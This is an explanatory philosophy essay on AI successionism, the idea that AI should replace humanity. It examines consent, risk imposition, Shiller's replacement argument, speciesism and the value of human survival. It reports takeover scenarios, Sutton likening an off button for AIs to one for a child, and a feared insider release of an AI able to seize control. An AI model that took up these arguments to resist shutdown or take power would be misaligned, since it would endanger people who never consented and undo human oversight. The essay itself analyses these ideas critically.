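# The ethics of advocating an AI successor to humanity, and who may accept the risk of extinction for others

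## What do people mean by a successor to humanity?

AI succession is the idea that artificial minds will, or should, replace humanity as the leading intelligence on Earth. A *successor* is such a mind, or a civilisation of them. *Successionism* is the view that humanity should create or welcome a successor, even if humans then die out. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea of succession its best-known modern form in the 1980s. It was then a topic for books about the far future, but people who build AI systems now argue about it.

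Some who find the idea attractive say "I would accept being replaced", while others say "we should be replaced". On most moral views, people have a good deal of authority over their own lives, and the first statement concerns only the speaker's. The second concerns more than eight billion people, who have not been asked. When someone says both, the modesty of the first statement can make the second sound more generous than it is.

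Four questions therefore need separate answers. Would it be good if artificial minds flourished and humans were gone? May a person accept death or replacement for themselves? May anyone accept that risk on behalf of others? And is it wrong to argue in public for humanity's replacement? This last question became a practical one when Elon Musk's company xAI fired an employee, Michael Druggan, over his posts on the subject.

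Agreeing with one of these does not mean agreeing with the next. Someone may expect the successor's world to be splendid and still deny that anyone has the right to create it. People can also delight in a new thing without wanting it to replace the old. *Alignment and Succession*, a critique of successionism on the forum LessWrong, describes an engineered forest with glowing mushrooms, trees with natural handholds and no mosquitoes. Someone can long to walk in such a forest without wanting it to replace every existing one.

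### Four scenarios

Replacement could mean very different things for the people alive when it happened. Writers mostly have four scenarios in mind: dwindling, transformation, handover and forcible displacement.

In *dwindling*, people choose to have fewer and fewer children while artificial minds take over running civilisation, and the last human dies of old age. This is *human extinction*, the death of every biological human with none to follow, but without any killing. Some people wanted a peaceful extinction before the present debate began. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, whose supporters give up having children so that the rest of nature can recover. They do not have a successor in mind, so extinction and succession are separate ideas, and either could happen without the other.

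In the *transformation* scenario, people change themselves until they are no longer recognisably human. They might rebuild their bodies, or they might upload, which means copying the structure of a brain into software that runs as a mind. The investor Peter Thiel wants the bodily kind. Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then said he would rather keep his body than become a program that simulates him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for uploading. Torres doubts that people would survive uploading. If two copies of the program were both the original person and one stopped running, that person would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense, so the copies cannot be that person.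 The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls pressing the upload button an expensive form of suicide. If they are right, some people who think they are choosing transformation would be choosing to die and leave a copy behind.

A *handover* is the deliberate transfer of final decision-making power from humans to AI. It does not require anyone to die. The writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends a version in which people pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their values accordingly, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, people also willingly give power to trustworthy AIs in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. By late 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly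 arguing about the merits of a handover. If the transfer really is final, people who later regret it cannot take the power back.

That leaves *forcible displacement*, in which AI takes over and humans who did not agree die as a result. A person can want this as well as fear it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes motives for mass killing that could spread in the future, including the wish for a "fresh start" in which AI without human flaws replaces humans.

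The scenarios are less distinct than their names suggest. Nina Panickssery's *Why I Am Not a Successionist* gives a borderline case in a thought experiment about chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas grow clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. From the outside, the chimpanzees' decline would look just like dwindling, but dwindling has to be chosen, and the chimpanzees never chose this. A handover that people come to regret is also hard to classify. It may begin with everyone's agreement and end in forcible displacement, because by then nobody would have the power to stop it.

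### How the idea spread

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that people pass on knowledge outside their genes, and have done so faster and faster since the invention of movable type. Once every essential human function has an artificial counterpart, machines could continue this cultural evolution, including their own design, "without us, and without the genes that built us". Human DNA would then be "out of a job". According to a record at Elon University, *Wired* wrote in the headline of a 1995 profile of Moravec that robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and then displace people as the dominant form of life. It added that Moravec was not worried, because the robots would love us.

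Moravec described more than one scenario. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he proposed gradually lowering the retirement age to birth, so that industries run by robots would support the whole human race. That life of leisure is close to handover. The publisher's synopsis of his later book *Robot*, reproduced by the bookseller Blackwell's, describes many people uploading themselves as "ex humans", which is transformation, and robots eventually supplanting the rest. Moravec's phrase for the machines, "children of our minds", links these scenarios, since parents usually hope that their children will go further than they did. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because parents who make way for a child give up something of their own, whereas most humans had no part in creating the machines that would succeed them all.

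The next well-known episode is a private quarrel between Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that holding it back would be wrong. A *Wall Street Journal* essay retold the story in October 2025, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* carries long extracts from it. Musk gave his own version under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", a word that animal ethicists coined for people who favour their own species merely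 because it is theirs. Fortune (2026) dates the meeting to 2015 and reports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

Both accounts are second-hand, and one comes from a rival who was giving evidence in his own case. But both include the charge of prejudice, which deserves an answer whoever made it. If a digital mind can be conscious and have a life that goes well or badly, then what it is made of seems a poor reason to ignore its interests. Someone can accept this and still object to being killed for its sake without being prejudiced, just as they could refuse to die for a stranger of their own species.

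Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. When the *Wall Street Journal* essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct eventually, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He also compared AIs to children, and asked whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing.

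The condition in Sutton's reply is demanding, and nobody knows whether it will ever be met. The change of subject is more striking. The questioner described forcible displacement and asked about one man's peace of mind, and Sutton answered with what would be best for the universe. Neither mentioned the people who would die or whether they had agreed to it.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, reached a wider public after Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Beff Jezos, helped to start the movement online in 2022. Its followers want technology and markets to develop as fast as possible, and they present the growth of intelligence as a process that physics favours. In its founding notes, the movement professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Taken literally, this is indifference, which may be little better than hostility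 for the people put at risk. Someone without allegiance to biology need not want humans gone, and may be glad to have them around, but has no special reason to slow down if speed endangers them.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, has turned these attitudes into a programme. In June 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor", which *Wired* covered in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He argues that advanced AI development should aim to create an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his earlier description of a successor that surpasses humans in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and has greater moral value as a result. His later writing emphasises two traits above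 others. The successor must be conscious, so that its existence is worth something to it, and "autopoietic", by which he means able to keep creating new powers and forms of itself without limit.

By these requirements, an AI without consciousness that killed everyone in pursuit of some trivial goal would be a disaster to Faggella. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ideas of succession have gained momentum, and notes that he also opposes the torment and destruction of humans. However, the requirements cover only the successor's traits and not how it comes to power, so an AI could in principle meet all of them and still take power in a way that most people had refused.

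Faggella's guests do not all mean what he means by a successor. In his interview series, he asks which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", as he puts it in *Joscha Bach*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, according to the title of Faggella's episode *Joe Carlsmith*, takes the successor to be a wiser civilisation that uses AI, which might well include humans. A further symposium, an invitation-only event held in New York in September 2025, included outright dissent, as Sigal Samuel describes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and insisted that this option was still open. Samuel concludes that people need a new humanism before the successionists win.

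It is hard to say how many successionists there are. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told the *Wall Street Journal* essayist that their number is small but that they hold "stations of great influence", and that he keeps hearing the idea from AI researchers at dinners and parties. Torres, writing in 2025, calls the plan to replace humanity with separate AIs wildly popular in Silicon Valley. Panickssery has the impression that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI. These are three observers' impressions of their own circles, and they disagree. Still, they make it likely that some successionists hold influential positions, which matters more than their number when the question is about imposing risk on others.

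### Musk's bootloader

For over a decade, Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, the short program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. Arena's *The Silicon Man* records that in August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it was becoming more probable that they were. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without saying he hoped it was wrong. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

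Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, and Torres collected several of their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines", and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but still stressed the dangers of AI.

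The post is too short to decide between them. It doesn't say that humans will die out or that they should. Months earlier, Musk had told a jury that Page's attitude to human extinction was insane and that he himself hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, though he had a strong incentive to appear as humanity's defender. On the other side, Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes him predicting that AI bots "will be more human than human".

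Over the twelve years, Musk's forecast hardly changed, but its tone went from regret to something like satisfaction. A "success condition" for a bootloader depends only on what the bootloader starts. By that standard, humanity could succeed completely whether or not it survived, and nothing in the post suggests that the difference matters. That alone makes the critics' alarm understandable, even if they were wrong about what Musk wants.

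### The dispute over the label

The day after Musk's post, Torres (2026) complained in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that journalists had focused on one faction, the people who want to build new AIs that push humanity aside. Torres accepts the word "successionist" for this group. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that plan and want humans to be transformed, and they hope to be among the first to merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres thinks both camps favour human extinction and disagree only about who should come next, so a public that watches only for successionists will miss the larger group.

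The argument distinguishes between creating or becoming posthuman beings and letting those beings replace humanity. People who accept the first step but reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and those who accept both hold the replacement view. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because ordinary humans would be obsolete in every field and would still use resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes, so no one would have a reason to keep them.

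The complaint is sound as a point about vocabulary. Samuel's definition in Vox is narrow. It covers only people who regard AI as "our rightful heir" and think it wrong even to align AI with human values. Moravec, who expected the machines to "share our goals and values", would hardly qualify. But Torres also counts people as favouring extinction if Torres expects extinction to follow from what they do favour. One example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, although Torres concedes that he would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Torres's prediction may be right, but that depends on what the posthumans would care about, since beings that cared about humans could keep them alive without giving up much. Someone who wrongly expects humans to survive has taken a terrible risk with other people's lives, which is a serious charge but doesn't mean they wanted those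 people dead.

Panickssery draws the same distinction as Torres and gives it far more moral weight. She compares humans gradually becoming something new to apes evolving into humans, and replacement by a separate AI to the case of the llamas. She would choose the slower future with real descendants even if the AI's future contained more total value. Yet the distinction between descendants and outsiders overlooks people who do not want to be transformed. If half of humanity uploads and half declines, those who decline still face dwindling, handover or forcible displacement, and may take little comfort in their new rulers' human ancestry.

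### Terms for judging the idea

Whether those people would be wronged depends partly on consent. *Actual consent* is agreement that a competent, informed person gives without coercion. *Hypothetical consent is* agreement that a person would give under stated conditions but has not given. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor involves hypothetical consent, because it describes what a person would gladly prefer on meeting such a being, and nobody has met one. Consent matters because it can work as a *waiver*, an act by which a person gives up a claim of their own, so that what would have wronged them no longer does. A patient who agrees to surgery waives their own claim not to be cut by the surgeon, but cannot waive that claim for another patient by doing so.

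*Standing* is the moral authority to accept a risk for a person or group, so that exposing them to it does not wrong them. Adults ordinarily have it for themselves, and parents have a limited form of it for their children. Philosophers also use "moral standing" to mean mattering morally for one's own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel uses it this way in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, where he asks whether some future beings might have more of it than humans do. Even if they did, mattering more would not give them or their makers the authority to accept a risk of death for somebody else.

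*Risk imposition* means raising someone else's chance of harm without their agreement. One can judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the result is known, or *ex post*, by what happens to people once it is. The two judgments can differ, because a gamble that gives everyone a good chance of a far longer life may improve each person's prospects and still end up killing everyone.

Another question is whose good counts. On the *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better even if it benefits no one who would exist regardless of the choice. The happiness of billions of artificial minds would then be a reason to create them, even though they would not have missed it if they had never existed. The philosopher Derek Shiller uses this kind of reasoning to argue for replacing humanity. On the *person-affecting view*, an act matters for its effects on particular people, usually those who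 exist now or will exist anyway. A person who dies to make room for artificial minds therefore has a complaint, while minds that are never built have none.

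## Would a better successor make human extinction acceptable?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) makes the most careful moral case for replacing humanity. It starts from a premise most people accept, that the living should not ruin the world for those who come later, and concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction. Accelerationists appeal instead to evolution, physics or the destiny of intelligence.

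### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural minds, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever free will humans have. He admits that consciousness is the controversial part. His brief defense is that if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a machine built from them would act as humans do, and it would be hard not to think that it also had experiences like theirs.

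He also assumes that designers could leave out humanity's faults. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival rather than well-being, so people age, want things they cannot have, and are cruel to one another. A designed mind need not inherit these faults, and could be wise, caring, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

The moral premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause matters because large choices nearly always change who is born. Under a different energy policy, people would meet at different times and have different children. Those children could not complain that the policy had made their lives worse, since without it they would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity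 problem.

Shiller supports this principle by comparing it with another, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle. Under this second principle, people should not make themselves better off by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if their choice changes who those generations are. Most people who think it wrong to heat the planet for economic gain accept something like it. Shiller argues that they must also accept the duty to benefit future generations.

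Shiller distrusts the general distinction behind the obvious reply, that doing harm is worse than failing to help, and thinks it is especially hard to apply here. If every policy leads to different people existing, no policy lowers the well-being of any particular future person. A policy can then lower future well-being only in the sense that another policy would have led to more of it, and that is equally true of passing up a better future. Nor can we compare the outcome with where history was heading anyway, because that depends on the choice. He also argues on practical grounds that most large policies do some damage in the far future, so if benefits to later people had no moral weight, nothing could make up for that damage and people could hardly adopt any policy.

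The last step in Shiller's argument is that land, energy and materials are finite, and the resources that sustain humans could instead support artificial beings with much better lives. He concludes that once people can design such beings and sustain them more efficiently than humans, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give these beings the resources. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He finds it about as plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth, and with it the suffering of wild animals.

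His thesis is narrower than it sounds. Humanity would dwindle, with each generation smaller than the last or replaced by artificial children, who would keep the last humans company. He does not defend replacing people against their wishes, and he does not want anyone to commit suicide. He also leaves open whether anyone is obliged to take part. A right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to keep having natural children, in which case replacement is only "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

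Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give human life its depth, since an achievement means little without a chance of failure. He answers that designers could include whatever limits make a life better, even a weakness for gambling or bad luck in love, and that it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that it would be better to improve humans through medicine. He expects building a good design to be easier than repairing a bad one, and he adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland. The third is that humanity is valuable because it adds to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people, and that a token number of humans could still live on in small communities.

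Shiller's concession that small human communities could remain changes his thesis more than he acknowledges. He is then defending a claim about who should get most of the resources, with extinction as the extreme case. He also considers only one planet's resources. Minds that need neither food nor air could live elsewhere, and then humans might not compete with them.

He also allows readers to treat the argument as a reductio, which refutes a set of premises by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then say which premise is false. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they existed. They could also argue that humans have something irreplaceable, or that people owe very little to future generations.

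### A worked sum

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on whose welfare counts. A "good year" is a year of life as good as a fairly happy human's. Eight billion people are alive, each with forty good years left. If humanity continues, another 100 billion people will be born over the next thousand years, each with eighty good years.

Now suppose instead that humanity dwindles because nobody has any more children. Each living person loses two good years to loneliness and regret, and the freed resources support 500 billion artificial minds with 200 good years each. In a third case, AIs kill everyone at once and the same artificial minds follow. The table gives the results in billions of good years.

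| | People now alive | Future humans | Artificial minds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity carries on | 320 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,320 |
| Humanity dwindles | 304 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,304 |
| AIs kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The *total view*, the best-known impersonal view, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. On this view, dwindling is about twelve times as good as carrying on. A person-affecting count that includes only people now alive favors carrying on, because dwindling would deprive them of 16 billion good years. This count excludes future humans as well as the artificial minds, because the choice determines whether any of them will exist.

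The bottom row is disturbing because killing eight billion people lowers the total by only about 0.3 per cent, leaving it twelve times as high as if humanity had carried on. Shiller rules out killing, but there is no basis for that in the calculation, so his limits must come from some other part of morality, such as people's rights over their own lives.

### Would the successor's life be worth living?

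The example assumes that the artificial minds are conscious and happy. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version of what might follow humanity, and says he expects something in between. In the optimistic version, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that humans could not understand, and remember their makers fondly. In the pessimistic version, a machine that has no experiences and exists only to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

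He gives reasons to worry about even a very capable successor. Perhaps only a few kinds of useful information processing are conscious, and AI systems have nothing that resembles the brain waves linked to consciousness in humans. A society of AIs might work more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and training AIs relentlessly towards one goal could eliminate it. Shiller avoids these problems by taking the right design as a premise, but people who really had to decide could not assume it.

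On the total view, however, doubts about consciousness weaken the case for replacement less than one might expect. If the artificial minds in the example might have no experiences, and therefore zero welfare, Dwindling would still have the higher expected total as long as the chance that they were conscious was above roughly 8 per cent. If they could fill many galaxies, a far smaller chance would be enough. The possibility of suffering makes a bigger difference. If their lives might be as bad as they could otherwise be good, the chance of good lives would have to be above 54 per cent, and no one knows enough to estimate that chance so precisely.

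Matthew Barnett, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that uncertainty about the successor's worth does not by itself favour either delaying AI or building it. Many effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, want to delay AI because they fear that human extinction would destroy nearly all future value. Barnett objects that an asteroid that wiped out complex life would leave nothing behind, whereas AIs that killed or overpowered humans could go on to build a civilisation across the universe. He concludes that utilitarians who want a delay need evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. He has seen little such evidence, and he suspects that many of them are relying on a preference for their own species. He still calls the death of everyone now alive a moral disaster.

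In the discussion that followed, one critic accused Barnett of shifting the burden of proof, since the claim that the two civilisations would have comparable worth is also a strong one. Another argued that humans share genes and culture with their descendants, so the next generation is much more likely than any AI to care about the same things. Barnett replied that the AIs people actually build will have learned from human data.

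Neither side can show that its preferred future would be better, but if humanity survives, it can still build a successor later, when it knows more about which minds are conscious. If a successor replaced humanity and turned out to feel nothing, it would have no reason to bring humans back. However, people whom advanced AI might have saved will die during the wait, a loss the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to weigh in 2026.

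### Can minds that never exist have a complaint?

On the person-affecting view, even artificial minds that would certainly be happy have no complaint if nobody builds them. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017) gives this thought a basis in contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. She lists four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist.

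If she is right, unbuilt minds have no claim to exist, which removes the benefit on which Shiller's argument depends. But unborn humans have no claim to exist either. On her view, an extinction that did no unwanted harm to anyone alive would wrong no one, with or without a successor. Someone who thinks humanity ought to continue for centuries will need a different argument.

If only people who exist regardless of the choice can matter, it is also hard to explain why wrecking the climate would wrong people two centuries from now, since they will owe their existence to the same decisions. Shiller predicted this problem and thinks few people will accept the implication.

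A more moderate position may avoid the problem. People could have a duty to provide decent conditions for whoever comes to exist, but no duty to bring anyone into existence or to create the happiest beings possible. A generation would break this duty by ruining the climate, but not by having ordinary children with decent lives. This would separate the two principles that Shiller says must be accepted or rejected together. The position's weakness is that it gives no reason to choose a splendid future over a merely decent one, even when the splendid one requires no sacrifice.

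In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Simon Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek (2019) argue against an assumption they find in both Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that people who might never exist have no complaint about not existing. If they are right, extinction without any successor is worse than Finneron-Burns allows. Their objection is less useful against replacement by AI, because if possible beings have claims, then possible artificial minds have them as well as possible humans, and someone must still decide which group should get the planet's resources.

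### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Shiller expects people to resist his conclusion because they are attached to their own kind, which he compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Page is said to have made the same accusation against Musk. The British philosopher Bernard Williams answered it in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". According to a description of the lecture in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said the accusation involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

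A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, reconstructs Williams's argument that humans are more important *to us* and that this needs no further justification. When rescuers hear that there is a human in a burning building, that alone is enough to make them try to save the person. Critics object that a racist also says "she's one of us". According to Williams, these critics suppose that people who favour humans believe humans are more important from the viewpoint of the universe. He replies that the universe has no viewpoint. He suspects utilitarians of mistakenly assuming such a viewpoint themselves, since they judge suffering as an impartial observer outside the world would.

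If Williams is right, Sutton's remark about humans "holding the universe back" makes no sense, because the universe has no ambitions to frustrate. Williams imagined a conflict between humans and superior but disgusting visitors from space. As Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts, he thought the only question left to ask in such a conflict would be "Which side are you on?"

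The teaching notes also raise two good objections. People who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view, so they don't need the universe's viewpoint either. And calling the preference a loyalty does not show that it is acceptable. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer have criticised Williams too. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against several complaints, including that he underestimates how much the preference resembles racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

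Preferring one's own can justify some acts but not others. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not injure the stranger's child to get hers into a better school. Similarly, preferring humans would be a poor excuse for tormenting a conscious AI. Declining to create a successor is different because racism wrongs people who exist, and if nobody builds the artificial minds, there is no one to discriminate against.

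Panickssery makes a similar case from family life. She agrees that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to defend. But she would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks successionists ask her to deny this preference altogether. One commenter replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. That is a fair reply to the claim that biology makes a preference right. However, people who think carefully about their urge to hurt opponents usually come to regret it, while few come to regret loving their families. Panickssery hopes people will agree to protect everyone's right to such preferences, and she does not ask strangers to prefer her family to their own.

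Barnett doubts that most people care much about the species as such. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans take their place. He suspects that most people would choose the utopia. They probably would, but the utopia is also far better for them. The example shows that there is a limit to what they would sacrifice for the survival of the species, but that limit could still be high.

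This loss matters to Shiller's argument because the Future Beneficence Principle requires only comparatively small sacrifices. If a great many people long for grandchildren, or need to believe that other humans will follow them, extinction would be a large sacrifice for them, and the principle does not require it. Shiller calls such attachments biases that a fair-minded reader should set aside. But a person who loses what they care about most suffers a loss whether or not they can justify caring about it.

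The philosopher Toby Handfield argues more generally that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to eventually favour hastening extinction, and thinks the conflict between the two kinds of reasons may be tragic.

### What would be lost

Philosophers disagree about what makes extinction bad, and Torres has sorted their views into three groups. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process in which people die, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but philosophers dispute whether anything is bad about being extinct.

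A catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week gets worse with every death. On *equivalence views*, it stops getting worse when the last person dies, because nobody remains to suffer from humanity's absence. On *further-loss views*, it becomes much worse at that point, because all the good that humanity might still have achieved is lost. On *pro-extinctionist views*, the last person's death makes things better.

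Torres leans towards the equivalence view. On this view, an AI that killed everyone would cause the worst possible catastrophe, but only because of the deaths and suffering, and a happy successor would not make up for them. Painless, instant killing is a harder case. Followers of Epicurus, who thought that death cannot harm the person who dies, might find nothing bad in it, while most equivalence theorists would still count the lost years of life as a harm.

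Further-loss theorists often begin with the philosopher Derek Parfit's famous comparison of peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. Some writers who include digital people have put the possible number at 10^58 or more. If the loss consists of these future lives, a successor could prevent most of it. The difference between Parfit's two wars would then be much smaller, provided that the machines that outlived humanity had good lives.

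Torres points out that two further-loss theorists, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If an AI of that kind killed every *Homo sapiens*, "humanity" in their sense would survive, although they could still call the killing a horrible catastrophe. Two people can therefore both promise to prevent human extinction while one of them is working to bring about the end of *Homo sapiens* that the other fears.

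Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to go extinct, either because human life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most of them condemn violence. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children because coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people die out without anyone killing them. If an AI murdered everyone, pro-extinctionists who condemn violence would be appalled by the murders but would still welcome humanity's extinction. They would not necessarily welcome the successor, because by Benatar's reasoning, creating 500 billion new minds that can suffer would harm every one of them.

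Everyone now alive will die even if humanity does not. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that the key difference between this and extinction seems to be that others will survive them, and he asks why that should matter. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two answers: that people have reason to maximise the number of happy lives, and that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, as a natural wonder might be. Replacement is attractive on the first answer but hard to defend on the second, because a better successor would not make up for the loss of humanity, just as hanging a better painting does not make up for burning an old one.

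Whether Frick's answer can be used against a successor depends on what humanity is, which Frick leaves open. In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns doubts that most people, when pressed, mean simply all living humans. They seem to mean something more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. A university, for example, can outlive everyone who has taught there. If humanity is an institution of this kind, artificial minds that kept up its languages and sciences might belong to it, much as Moravec hoped, which would make Frick's answer harder to use against a successor.

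In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler argues that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own. Most people can lead full lives knowing that they will die, but he thinks much of what they do would stop seeming worthwhile if they learned that the human race was about to disappear. He has also written that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and that songs, jokes, friendships and family celebrations would vanish with the people who take part in them.

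A successor would relieve some of the distress Scheffler describes. A physicist might be content for artificial minds to finish her theory, but a man teaching his grandchildren a language with few remaining speakers might not be consoled that a machine could preserve it perfectly. Scheffler's argument is about how the prospect of extinction would affect people now alive, so even someone who gives no weight to unborn humans has reason to consider it.

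### The quarrel over utilitarians in AI companies

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, turned this philosophical dispute into an accusation against particular companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argued that a large share of the people who develop AI are drawn to total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most total welfare. If AIs can get more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, they become real "utility monsters", philosophers' name for imaginary beings so good at turning resources into happiness that a utilitarian would have to give them everything.

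Hendrycks worries about what these developers would do if they had to choose between human control and future happiness, though he does not claim that they want humans to die. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in control of society, and utilitarians inside a company thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness. They might release an AI able to take over and accept the risk of extinction. He calls this an insider threat and suggests that, once AI systems can do more of the research, the government should block utilitarian influence in the companies.

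Hendrycks offers too little evidence for his charge. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because it will be fitter to survive. The essay also lists marriages, a shared house and other ties between senior staff and effective altruism. These ties show only that these people know one another, and Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

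Readers answered him in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader didn't recognise the movement in his description, saying it is almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. The reader also pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control, because AIs might have no welfare, might suffer, or might build a poor future. Another thought that people who want a flourishing successor must first solve the alignment problem, since an AI with arbitrary goals would not pursue anyone's welfare. Someone replied that a misaligned AI might wipe out humans and still look after its own welfare very well.

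Hendrycks considers impartiality mistaken because it can lead to a conclusion that most people hate. A commenter replied that impartiality would also have led slave owners to a conclusion they hated. A repugnant conclusion is still some evidence against a theory, and Shiller's reductio depends on this. But the evidence is weaker when the people who find the conclusion repugnant also benefit from the present arrangement, as humans do here.

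Hendrycks recommends an alternative called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to. An embarrassing example from Eigenism's founding paper, raised in the thread, gives the family dog about 75 per cent as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Partiality needs limits too, and finding the right ones is no easier than avoiding the utility monster under utilitarianism.

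Bostrom proposed a way to avoid the conflict long before this quarrel. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined devoting nearly all of the reachable universe to maximising pleasure while setting aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans. The pleasure-maximisers would give up about one galaxy in a hundred billion. Later he and Carl Shulman described a split in which artificial "super-beneficiaries" get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. That share is generous only because the universe is so large; the same share of the Earth would support 800,000 people at today's standard of living.

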